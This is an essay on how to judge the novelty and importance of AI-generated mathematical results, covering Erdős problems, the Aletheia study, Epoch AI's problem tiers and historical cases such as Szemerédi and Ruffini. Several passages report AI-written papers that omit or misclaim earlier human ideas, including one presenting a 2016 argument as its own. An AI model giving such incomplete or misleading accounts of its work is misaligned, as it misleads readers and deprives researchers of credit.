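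Tao used Navier–Stokes as his example on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution. He observed that engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, so an answer would do little for them directly. Much of the problem's value lay in the mathematics people might develop while working on it. Tao warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem "as a source of further advances". For example, mathematicians could lose their main reason to look for a better route, because the credit for solving the problem would already have gone to someone else.

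The burst of work after the Riemann proof suggests that people will study a solved problem if they care enough about it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary problems, because the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics. Whether people study the proofs of less famous results may depend largely on whether mathematicians get credit for explaining them.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit comparable to what people have received for solving an open problem. McBurnett reports that Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly argue that recognition should move towards exposition, teaching and synthesis. Such work is harder to judge than a proof, since no program can check whether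 an explanation has helped anyone. Goodhart's law could apply to explanations too, if AI systems learn to write ones that impress referees without helping readers understand.

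## How can one tell whether a solution contains a new idea?

To judge whether a proof contains a new idea, someone has to compare it with earlier work, which may be obscure or belong to another field. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct without this comparison. First judgements of novelty are often wrong, as the Erdős problems that people gave to AI systems between October 2025 and early 2026 showed.

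### Degrees of novelty

| Degree | What the solver contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution found in the literature | a reference to a published answer | ChatGPT's reference for Erdős problem 339 |
| Rediscovery | an argument for something that others had already proved | AI answers to Erdős problem 397 |
| Routine use of a known technique | a new answer by a standard method | GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 728 |
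| New combination of known ideas | a connection that nobody had made | the use of algebraic number theory against the unit distance conjecture |
| New technique | a method that also works on other problems | Stepanov's method of 1969 |
| New theory | concepts that reorganise a subject | Galois's theory of equations |

The boundaries are not sharp. A new combination can become a technique if people later use it elsewhere, so the right label for a solution may change.

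### The announcement of October 2025

Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to recover lost solutions. Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. After that, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

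Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, according to Nusca's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

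Bloom also called GPT-5's ability to search the literature useful and impressive. The search takes some mathematical skill, because a paper may answer one of Erdős's questions without mentioning Erdős. But the ideas in the ten solutions came from the papers GPT-5 found.

### Old solutions and familiar arguments

That winter, AI systems began producing their own arguments for problems on Bloom's site, and people kept announcing old results as new. Within a few hours of seeming new, Barreto and Price's solution to problem 333 turned out to repeat a known result. Barreto admitted that this was the second time he had made such a mistake, and asked the site's other users to search the literature more carefully. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-assisted work on problems 281 and 1026 also repeated known results.

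Nobody found an earlier solution to problem 728, but the AI solution's argument was familiar. Barreto, a co-author of Feng and Trinh, stresses that the AI solutions he helped to obtain for problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 closely follow earlier human arguments. The last three appear to draw on work by Carl Pomerance. The solution to 205 resembles an informal argument that Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had posted in that problem's discussion.

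Tao set up a public wiki to record AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. Citing the wiki, Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to solved status. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. Quoting only the total would greatly overstate how much new mathematics AI had produced.

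In January, Tao described a trade-off between how much of a solution came from AI and how difficult or novel it was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and people had found very similar results in the literature for many of them. AI also improved existing solutions, for example by extending a partial answer to a full one. Moderately complicated and novel solutions came from people and AI working closely together. In the most difficult papers, people did most of the mathematics and used AI for secondary tasks such as writing code and finding references. Tao's description fit the evidence at the time, but the unit distance result four months later was an exception.

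### The Aletheia study

Feng and colleagues made the most careful count from this period. In one week of December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
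| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| New solutions, as far as the team could tell | 5 |

Mathematicians on the team, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed the 212 answers to 27 candidates for experts to examine. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

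Fifty of the technically correct answers did not solve the problem Erdős intended. In some cases Bloom's site or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the question too easy. More often, Aletheia chose a valid meaning of a technical term, but not the one Erdős intended. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that the site had copied faithfully from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper.

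Of the 13 meaningful answers, five cited solutions already in the literature. Another three, to problems 397, 659 and 1089, were rediscoveries. The remaining five seemed new, although three solved only part of a problem.

Problem 397 shows how simple a problem on the list can be. It concerns the numbers 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on, where the nth number, B(n), counts the ways to choose n objects from 2n. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of some of these numbers equals a product of others, with no number used twice. One such case is

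B(2) × B(6) × B(49) = B(3) × B(4) × B(50).

To check it, we can use the fact that B(n + 1) is always (4n + 2)/(n + 1) times B(n). This makes B(50) exactly 3.96 times B(49). On the other side, B(2) × B(6) is 6 × 924 = 5,544, which is 3.96 times B(3) × B(4), or 20 × 70 = 1,400. The same pattern works for every whole number a above 1:

B(a) × B(2a + 2) × B(c) = B(a + 1) × B(2a) × B(c + 1), where c = 8a² + 8a + 1.

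There are therefore infinitely many cases, and the answer to Erdős's question is no. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, which GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI system also found later. People then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test.

Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs for the three rediscoveries and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions directly. But it could have absorbed them during training, or from other texts that drew on them, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The logs cannot rule this out, so it's hard to tell whether Aletheia rediscovered a solution or remembered it.

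The team's experts thought that none of the five apparently new solutions would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The answer to problem 652, for example, follows immediately from published results. The experts were most impressed by problem 1051, where Aletheia applied a classical test to the later terms of an infinite sum. They could not trace that solution to any particular human argument, and people working with AI later generalised it into a research paper.

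The count of new solutions fell from nine to five after further searches and private consultation with outside experts. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, as we would expect if one more earlier solution had been found. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as, at best, an upper bound on novelty.

They also consider it highly plausible that people had already found the remaining solutions but never thought them worth publishing. This may be true, but nobody can test it, and the same could be true of many minor results by human mathematicians. The published record is the only practical standard for judging novelty.

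### Why the literature is hard to search

Feng and colleagues spent more time on checking the literature and the intended meaning of each problem than on any other stage. Mathematicians have no complete index of what has been proved. Erdős alone wrote more than 1,000 papers, and before Bloom built his site, nobody had collected all the problems in them.

A search by topic can also miss an answer. A 1981 paper settles problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have known they were answering a question from Erdős. A counterexample to problem 707 appeared in a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall, decades before Erdős posed the problem, so a search for later work citing the problem could not have found it.

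A theorem's absence from Lean's library does not show that it is new, as *Beyond Correctness* (2026) explains. Many published theorems are missing because nobody has formalised them, and many trivial statements are missing because Lean can prove them automatically, so nobody needs to store them. *Beyond Correctness* also describes a program that formalises a paper's statements and tries to assess whether they are new. Such a program could speed up checking for novelty, but it would still have to recognise old results stated in unfamiliar language.

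AI write-ups often leave out their sources, which makes it harder to search for earlier ideas. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results and initially said that nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. Within about a week, specialists had found earlier ideas in two of the most exciting results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

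One of these results improves the best estimate of how densely balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but the AI-generated paper presented the argument as its own. Miller accused OpenAI of misconduct.

The other result answers a long-standing question about whether every group is sofic, which roughly means that simpler, finite groups can approximate it. OpenAI's model showed that at least one group is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first, but then read the proof as if a person had written it. He and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The combination was new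 and settled a question that experts on the earlier papers had left open, but it needed much less invention than the announcement implied.

A record of the model's working can sometimes reveal a source that the finished paper omits. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines part of OpenAI's October release, including a result about fast-moving charged particles. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites a related construction by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the finished paper never mentions them, so someone who reads only the paper could easily mistake the construction for a new one.

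### When are two proofs the same?

Even with every relevant paper at hand, mathematicians have no agreed test for whether a proof is new. For example, Avigad gives two proofs of a fact about sums of two squares, one by multiplying out brackets and the other by using norms. The usual way to show that norms multiply is to multiply out the same brackets, so we could call these one proof in two languages. We could also call them different, because only the second suggests what happens if we replace i with another square root.

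Adamczewski and Bloom faced the same difficulty when they sorted GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 into three distinct arguments. They describe one plan that works for a finite network. Two colours are enough for a network exactly when it has no loop with an odd number of links. The proof removes a few links at a time, destroying longer and longer odd loops until two colours are enough. It then restores the links in reverse order, using a third colour sparingly to repair the clashes. If two disproofs share this plan but differ in how the links are chosen, someone interested in the strategy might count one argument, while someone who wanted to improve the numerical bound might count two.

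Checking which earlier results each proof cites can make the comparison less subjective. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) uses this method to compare AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. The citations in separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in human proofs. If this also holds for research problems, agreement among several AI runs is weak evidence that their argument is the only natural one, since people might have taken another route.

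Citations are still an imperfect guide to ideas. Two proofs can use the same theorem for different purposes, or reach the same key insight through different theorems. *Proof Perplexity* (Das, 2026) proposes a probabilistic measure of how non-trivial a machine-generated proof is. The paper also points out that one reader may dismiss a step as a recombination of known results, while another values it because no person had seen the combination and it opens up further research. Better measurement won't settle this more basic disagreement, which is about what deserves to be called new rather than about the facts.

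### Filling gaps and breaking new ground

In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom compares known mathematics to a set of points. Their convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. Mathematicians specialise so narrowly that their knowledge has grown in spikes, with many gaps between them. Bloom writes that by the summer of 2026 AI had proved very good at filling these gaps by connecting existing ideas, often in creative and unexpected ways. He asks whether it can also push the hull's boundary outwards by inventing new techniques.

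Much good human mathematics also fills gaps, and Bloom himself sees immense value in new connections between fields. We therefore can't dismiss an AI's work simply because each part of it was already familiar.

The boundary between a new idea and a recombination of old ones is also unclear. Every valid proof is made of logical steps that mathematicians already accept, so at the finest scale all proofs are recombinations. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed a technique for fluid equations that combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a flow with a singularity. Well-behaved solutions and infinite sums were both familiar, but Quanta Magazine describes the strategy as a radical departure from the methods most mathematicians were using.

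In their version, each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. OpenAI's agents and the team of Alpöge and Buckmaster found ways to keep the combined force smooth for the equations they studied. In Bloom's picture, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa moved the boundary, and the AI-assisted work filled in a difficult region they had opened up. This division of credit is reasonable, but it relies on experts' sense of which step was the surprising one.

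Bloom's distinction is still useful if we apply the same standard to people and AI. A practical sign of a new technique is that it helps with problems other than the one it was made for. To check this, someone has to try the technique on other problems, but they don't have to decide whether its ingredients were new in an absolute sense.

### New techniques since August 2026

Some specialists have credited recent AI proofs with new techniques, although these judgements are early. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, reported the strongest first impression. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October release included a proof with a Lean certificate.

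Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of writing information with enough repetition that a quick test can detect errors. On the night of the release, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard ones (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Moshkovitz also found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant, and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. A specialist who knows the usual codes is likely to notice an unfamiliar one, but can't rule out an overlooked precedent in one evening.

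Xie's survey covers more results in less depth. It examines 38 of the release's 372 groups of papers, chosen because their problems are prominent. An AI read each group, usually picked out up to three devices from the proof and compared them with earlier work. Xie then reports whether the main device seems new, a new combination, incremental or unclear, and many of the verdicts are mixed. Only one of the 38 received the plain label "incremental". The code in the Unique Games proof was among the devices labelled new.

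These verdicts are provisional because "new" means only that the AI found no precedent, and for some groups it relied partly on what it already knew instead of doing a new search. The history of the Erdős problems suggests that some labels will be downgraded. Xie also found many cases where an established method was used in a new setting. For instance, the proof that Thompson's group F, a much-studied object, lacks a property called amenability uses a 1983 theorem about maps, apparently for the first time in such an argument.

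A proof in the October release shows that certain problems need very large circuits if the circuits have only three layers of logic gates. Xie has already used a lemma from that proof to obtain a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers, though the full proof of that bound is to follow in a separate paper. Axiom has also extended the method behind the Riemann proof to other number systems. That method is good evidence of a new technique, but not of one that AI invented alone, because it combined Stepanov's old idea with suggestions from both Alpöge and Claude.

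No AI result has yet been a clear example of a new theory. Xie found nothing comparable to perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced around 2011 and number theorists use to move questions into settings where they are easier to answer. But Xie looked for techniques inside individual proofs, and covered only about a tenth of the release. A theory is hard to recognise that way, because its concepts turn out to be useful across many problems, including some that are posed only after the concepts appear.

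## Can a problem's importance be rated before it is solved?

Mathematicians regularly rate unsolved problems when they choose what to work on, offer prizes or put together a benchmark, though nobody can judge the novelty of a solution before it exists. They consider a problem's age, the number of serious attempts to solve it, any prize money, its links to other questions and expert opinion. All of these can mislead, and some indicate difficulty better than importance.

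### Signals of importance and difficulty

An old problem looks important because people seem to have tried and failed to solve it for a long time. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI emphasised that its August results answered questions that nobody had made progress on for at least a decade. But a decade without progress can mean either that experts kept failing or that nobody tried. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved had been forgotten until Bloom's website made them popular.

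A problem can also stay open because mathematicians expect its answer to be messy. Number theorists wanted an explicit description of a group that captures the symmetries of all polynomial equations over the 2-adic numbers, a number system in which two numbers are close if a high power of 2 divides their difference. They had such a description for every odd prime but not for 2, and the last major work was from the 1980s. David Roe, who proposed the problem for Epoch AI's collection, wrote in *The absolute Galois group of Q2* that the answer was "likely to be messy" and that he expected no major conceptual developments. In June 2026 he got an answer from Claude Fable 5 that passed Epoch's verifier.

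The number of serious attempts is better evidence than a problem's age, which includes years when nobody tried. Contributors to Epoch AI's pilot gave estimates ranging from 2–4 mathematicians to 50–100. These estimates are rough because people seldom publish failed attempts. Many failures also show only that the methods tried did not work. For example, the Sensitivity Conjecture, which relates different measures of the complexity of a yes-or-no function, had been open since 1989. Aaronson ranked it among the most frustrating open problems in combinatorics and theoretical computer science in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, yet Hao Huang's 2019 proof took only a few pages.

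Erdős set his prizes according to how important or difficult he thought a problem was, so a large prize could reflect either. Bloom's 68 problems for FrontierMath Erdős include many with large prizes and many with none, and he left out some open problems with large prizes. A prize can also create interest in a problem as well as reflect it, as when OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems.

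A problem's links to other questions are more direct evidence of its importance. The Riemann hypothesis mattered partly because hundreds of theorems assumed it, although a disproof would have left those theorems without support. Links can also indicate difficulty. A conjecture that implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved statement about sequences of whole numbers, must be at least as hard to prove as Collatz.

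Most links are looser than these. One problem in Epoch's collection concerns Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a certain pattern has to appear. Epoch AI's *Ramsey numbers for book graphs* gives the contributor's view that a general construction would probably help to bound other Ramsey numbers too. The forecast is reasonable, but nobody can check it until there is a construction to reuse. The question dates from a 1978 paper but is still in Epoch's lowest tier, so age alone has not made it important.

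Experts can weigh all these signals together, but their tastes also affect their judgment. Bloom calls his selection of Erdős problems "very personal and subjective", and Litt writes in Epoch AI's editorial commentary that he does not care for some of the problems in its collection, though he is willing to defer to specialists. But Epoch's contributors suggest problems from their own research that they would like to see solved, so the specialists who know a problem best may also be the most inclined to overrate it.

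Experts' estimates of difficulty have not held up well against AI. Bloom chose his 68 problems as the hardest-looking and most interesting still open in August 2026, and Epoch AI (2026) has since listed 17 of them as solved, with or without AI. This doesn't mean he was wrong about their importance.

### Epoch AI's four tiers

Epoch AI sorts its open problems into four tiers of notability.

| Tier | Definition | Example |
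|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It bears on wider questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority. | Ramsey numbers for book graphs |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work solved problems like this. It would probably get little attention outside its subfield. | The symmetry group for the 2-adic numbers |
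| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn at least the outline of the solution. | A polynomial whose group is M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the result, which could be one of the year's best in all of mathematics. | An algorithm that recognises knots with unknotting number one (later withdrawn because of its verifier) |

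The highest tiers are predictions about how mathematicians would react to a solution, while the lowest depends mainly on the problem's history, which people can look up.

In the January pilot, contributors rated their own problems. For the larger collection released in July, the editorial board also reviewed each proposal, and the minimum rating was "moderately interesting". Where several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch chose cautiously, because it would be "disappointing" to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it. The tiers are meant to support statements such as "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but has not yet made a major advance", which a count of solutions alone could not justify.

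Contributors' guesses about solving times ranged from a week to ten years. Many contributors suspected that their guesses were no better than noise, though Epoch thought that such a wide range carried at least a little information. Nobody is likely to check the guesses, because no expert will spend months solving a problem again once its solution is public. In First Proof, the contributors knew how long they had spent on their questions, but those times were a poor guide to which questions AI could answer.

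### The Ramsey-style hypergraph problem

The first problem Epoch recorded as solved by AI came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. The problem concerns hypergraphs, which are collections of points, some of which are gathered into groups.

We can think of the points as people and the groups as committees, with everyone on at least one committee. Brian and Larson asked how many people there can be if, whichever committees we choose, at most n people sit on exactly one of the chosen committees. They called the largest possible number H(n).

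For example, eight people might form the committees {1, 3, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 8}. If we choose the first and third, four people (1, 3, 6 and 7) sit on exactly one of them. No other choice gives more than four, so H(4) is at least 8. Brian and Larson's upper bound rules out 9, so H(4) is exactly 8.

Before the AI solution, mathematicians knew only the first seven values of H(n). An undergraduate, Lauren Ostrea, found H(7) = 17 with a program that ran overnight to rule out 18. Brian estimated that a similar search for n = 15 would take around 10¹³⁸ years, even on very optimistic assumptions.

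Brian and Larson had proved that, for large n, H(n) lies between roughly ½n log₂ n and n ln n, so the lower bound is about 72% of the upper one. Epoch asked for an algorithm that builds hypergraphs large enough to raise the lower bound by some constant factor.

According to Brian in Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, the problem grew out of questions about when many infinite series converge together. A master's student, Jacob Page, had improved the lower bound slightly for most values of n, and a few other mathematicians had taken an interest. The consensus seemed to be that better bounds would need "some kind of conceptual breakthrough".

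Epoch AI also published Brian's advance ratings of the problem. He estimated that about ten mathematicians knew it well, that five to ten had made a serious attempt, and that an expert might need one to three months to solve it. He rated a solution as moderately interesting, publishable in a standard specialty journal and fairly likely to lead to more mathematics. He gave a 95–99% chance that the problem was solvable as stated.

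In March 2026 Barreto and Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. According to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, the model's construction, together with the known upper bound, shows that H(n) divided by n ln n approaches 1 as n grows. The lower bound therefore rose from about 72% of the upper bound to nearly all of it. The formal version proves an improvement of at least 4% on Brian and Larson's bound for every n from 15 upwards.

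Brian called it "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". He had wondered whether the AI's approach was possible, but it had seemed hard to work out. The solution therefore looks more like the completion of an idea an expert had already considered than the conceptual breakthrough people had expected to need.

Other models could solve the problem too. Epoch AI gave each model four tries. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed every time. Epoch did not check whether the successful models could also prove that their constructions worked in general.

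At the time, Epoch AI reported that the outcome matched Brian's advance rating, since he planned to publish the solution along with any further work it prompted. This was weak confirmation, because Brian both made the forecast and judged the result. On 31 July, Epoch removed the problem from the collection. It had decided that "in hindsight" the problem fell below the minimum bar for notability, whatever the AI solution contained.

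### Correction or moving goalposts?

Epoch had already removed another problem for a similar reason. It did so on 5 March 2026 because no solution to the problem would be publishable in its own right. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) likewise gave insufficient notability as the reason. The changelog also mentions an AI-generated solution to that problem, which people then developed further.

These removals could be honest corrections. The hypergraph problem was seven years old in 2026, so it did not meet the ten-year minimum age. Two independent teams probably had not worked on it either, since most of the people Brian named were his co-authors, his correspondents or students. Epoch did not say which condition the problem failed, but neither condition depends on who solved it. Keeping a problem that was too minor would have exaggerated what AI had achieved.

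A critic could answer that Epoch changed the standard for success after AI had met it. Epoch had described the benchmark as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". It mentioned no minimum age in its January announcement, and anyone could have seen then that the problem dated from 2019. The changelog lists two problems as removed for lack of notability, and AI had solved both. If people re-examine a problem's importance only after AI solves it, the collection will gradually lose AI's successes and keep equally minor problems that AI has not solved.

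One innocent explanation for the pattern is that minor problems are often easier, so they are more likely to be solved early. Epoch AI has also kept its ratings of some problems after AI solved them. For example, its *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2* credits Claude Fable 5 with the first solution and still rates the problem a "solid result", even though Roe had expected a messy answer and no new concepts.

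On balance, removing the hypergraph problem looks like a correction, but Epoch should have made it before the problem was solved. It would be fairer to review solved and unsolved problems together, preferably with reviewers who don't know which ones AI has solved. The original ratings should also stay on record so that readers can see how the assessment changed.

### Why a machine's success can lower a problem's standing

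An AI solution is a good reason to lower the estimate of a problem's difficulty. Suppose half the problems on a list are easy but overlooked and half are hard, and an AI solves 20% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones. About 95% of the problems it solves will then be easy. Bloom writes that he may have to revise his view of a problem's difficulty if the solution is simpler than expected, and that mathematicians have often had to do the same after human proofs.

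A problem seems easier in retrospect when it has been solved more than once. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that the older models Sol and Fable had also proved that non-sofic groups exist, once people asked them to. Part of the obstacle to that proof may have been that nobody had asked a capable model for it.

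But a problem doesn't become less important when it becomes less difficult. If number theorists needed the symmetry group for the 2-adic numbers before Claude found it, they needed it just as much afterwards. People can easily confuse importance with difficulty because mathematicians often treat difficulty as a sign of importance. People may also think less of anything a machine can do, as Klowden and Tao describe with chess.

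### The question and the solution

Contributors rate the notability "of a solution" on Epoch's form before any solution exists, so they have to imagine the solutions that seem likely and rate those. Brian chose the answer "most solutions should open new avenues", which allows for a solution that opens none.

The solution to an important problem can turn out to be uninteresting. Mathematicians care about Hadamard matrices partly because they want to know why one should exist for every order that is a multiple of 4. The matrix of order 668 settled the smallest such order for which none was known, but its signs have no visible pattern that would explain the general case. Bloom thinks some of Epoch's problems may be solved by combining clever brute force with obscure existing ideas, which he would find a little disappointing. Epoch AI concedes that only an analysis of the solutions will show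 which problems, if any, required new theory.

A minor question can also produce a useful method. In the eighteenth century, people in Königsberg wondered whether a single walk could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed that it could not. The answer itself mattered little, but his method became a starting point for graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

The hypergraph solution could still matter more than the question did. Brian wants to understand why the new lower bound matches the upper bound so well, which he says is unusual for problems of this type. If the reason applies to other Ramsey problems, mathematicians may keep using the method even though few of them cared about H(n).

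## Why does a result's importance often become clear only later?

A result matters to mathematics largely because of what people do with it, and most of that happens after it appears. The work that will use it may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Its proof may be correct but so awkward that someone has to restate it before others can apply its methods. A new proof also needs readers who can follow it and want to. Mathematicians faced these difficulties long before AI.

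### Importance as later use

Tao's 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* lists more than twenty qualities that can make mathematics good. Readers can judge some of them, such as rigour and elegance, as soon as a proof appears. Others depend on what happens later, such as whether a method is "useful", meaning that people will use it repeatedly in future work. Tao adds that the best mathematics is part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to new ones. He writes that it is difficult to predict with certainty which results will do this without the benefit of hindsight.

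His main example is Szemerédi's theorem, which concerns evenly spaced sequences of numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. In 1936 Erdős and Turán conjectured that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers, however small, contains such sequences of every length. Klaus Roth proved it for sequences of three numbers in 1953, and Endre Szemerédi proved it for every length in 1975.

Erdős paid Szemerédi a $1,000 prize for the theorem, but much of its importance came from what followed. Szemerédi's proof contained a lemma showing, roughly, that a simple model can approximate any very large network and need not get more complicated as the network grows. Tao writes that this lemma had a huge number of unexpected applications, including some in computer science. In 1977 Hillel Furstenberg found a completely different proof using ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over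 long periods, and his method led to many related theorems. Timothy Gowers found another using Fourier analysis, with much better numerical estimates, and other mathematicians found a fourth using hypergraphs.

None of the four proofs worked for the prime numbers, because primes become rarer among larger numbers and do not make up a positive proportion of all numbers. About 1 number in 14 is prime near a million, but only about 1 in 21 near a billion. In 2004 Ben Green and Tao combined ideas from several of the proofs to show that the primes also contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. They needed a construction from a paper that Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had retracted because of an unrelated error. In 1975 a reader could see that Szemerédi had settled a hard conjecture, but not that his theorem would help prove this result about primes, because several other ideas the proof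 needed did not exist yet.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and its by-products

In the 1630s Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Corry (2007) argues in *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem* that the problem stayed at the margins of number theory, with few mathematicians working on it seriously, for most of the 350 years that popular histories describe as a struggle for a proof. He concedes that some may have tried hard and published nothing.

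Mathematicians often say that a theorem mattered less than the tools people invented to prove it. The usual example is Ernst Kummer's work on Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1840s. When n is an odd prime, xⁿ + yⁿ splits into n factors if we allow complex numbers. Whole numbers break up into primes in only one way, and if the complex numbers in these factorisations always did too, Fermat's theorem would be much easier to prove. But unique factorisation can fail. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" to restore unique factorisation, and used them to prove Fermat's theorem for many exponents. Ideals, which developed from these numbers, are now basic objects in algebra.

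Ideal numbers also had origins beyond Fermat's problem, however. Varma explains that Kummer came across the problem while trying to generalise quadratic reciprocity, a law about remainders, and considered Fermat's theorem a "curiosity of number theory rather than a major item". *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* traces Kummer's key idea to substitutions that Carl Jacobi had used.

Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a clearer example of a result whose importance emerged later. Wiles proved a large part of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which links elliptic curves, the graphs of certain cubic equations such as y² = x³ − 2, to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Other mathematicians had already shown that this would imply Fermat's theorem. The link between these two major subjects has been far more useful than the theorem itself. Nobody could have foreseen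 it when Fermat stated the theorem in the 1630s, because mathematicians only developed modular forms about two centuries later.

### A proof without readers

Ruffini's 1799 argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree is a standard example of a neglected proof. Its length of 500 pages only partly explains the neglect. MacTutor's *Paolo Ruffini*, a biography in an online history of mathematics, describes how he sent the book to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, whose ideas he had built on. When Lagrange didn't answer, Ruffini sent a second copy and asked him to point out any mistakes. He wrote again in 1802 and still got no reply. Ruffini published further proofs in 1803, 1808 and 1813. One mathematician who did respond, Gianfrancesco Malfatti, misunderstood the argument and raised a mistaken objection.

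The historian Raymond Ayoub, quoted by MacTutor, suggests that mathematicians weren't ready to believe that no formula existed, and that they found Ruffini's use of permutations, or rearrangements, too exotic. By about 1820, many had stopped looking for a formula and started trying to prove that there wasn't one. In 1821, the year before Ruffini died, Augustin-Louis Cauchy wrote to him that his work proved the result completely.

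Cauchy was too generous, because Ruffini had assumed without proof that every root in a supposed formula could be expressed in terms of the equation's solutions using ordinary arithmetic. In the quadratic formula for x² + bx + c = 0, for example, the square root is the difference between the two solutions. Abel proved that the assumption holds in general.

The contrast between Ruffini's 500 pages and Abel's six is also misleading. Rice (2024), in *Abel Answers the Question of the Quintic*, explains that Abel paid for the 1824 booklet himself and shortened the argument to save on printing, leaving some steps unproved. Mathematicians eventually accepted a much longer version, published in 1826. Abel still had no secure position when he died in April 1829, aged 26, two days before a friend wrote to say he had found him a post in Berlin.

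Ruffini's ideas had meanwhile reached Abel through Cauchy. Abel's proof relies on an 1815 theorem of Cauchy's about how many values an expression can take when we rearrange its quantities. With five quantities a, b, c, d and e, the sum a + b + c + d + e has one value. The product of all the differences between them has two, because swapping two quantities reverses its sign, and a by itself has five. Cauchy's theorem implies that no expression in five quantities has exactly three or four values. Ruffini had already proved this, and Cauchy generalised some of his results. Most mathematicians therefore learned to use Ruffini's ideas without having read his work.

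### A proof that needed restating

Mathematicians were slow to accept that Kurt Heegner's work was correct, and only later saw how useful it was. It concerns number systems like the one above, built from √−d for a positive whole number d. The class number of such a system measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and is 1 when it holds. Carl Friedrich Gauss suspected in 1801 that his list of systems with class number 1 was complete. In modern terms, the list has nine systems, with d = 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. By 1934 mathematicians had shown that there could be at most one more.

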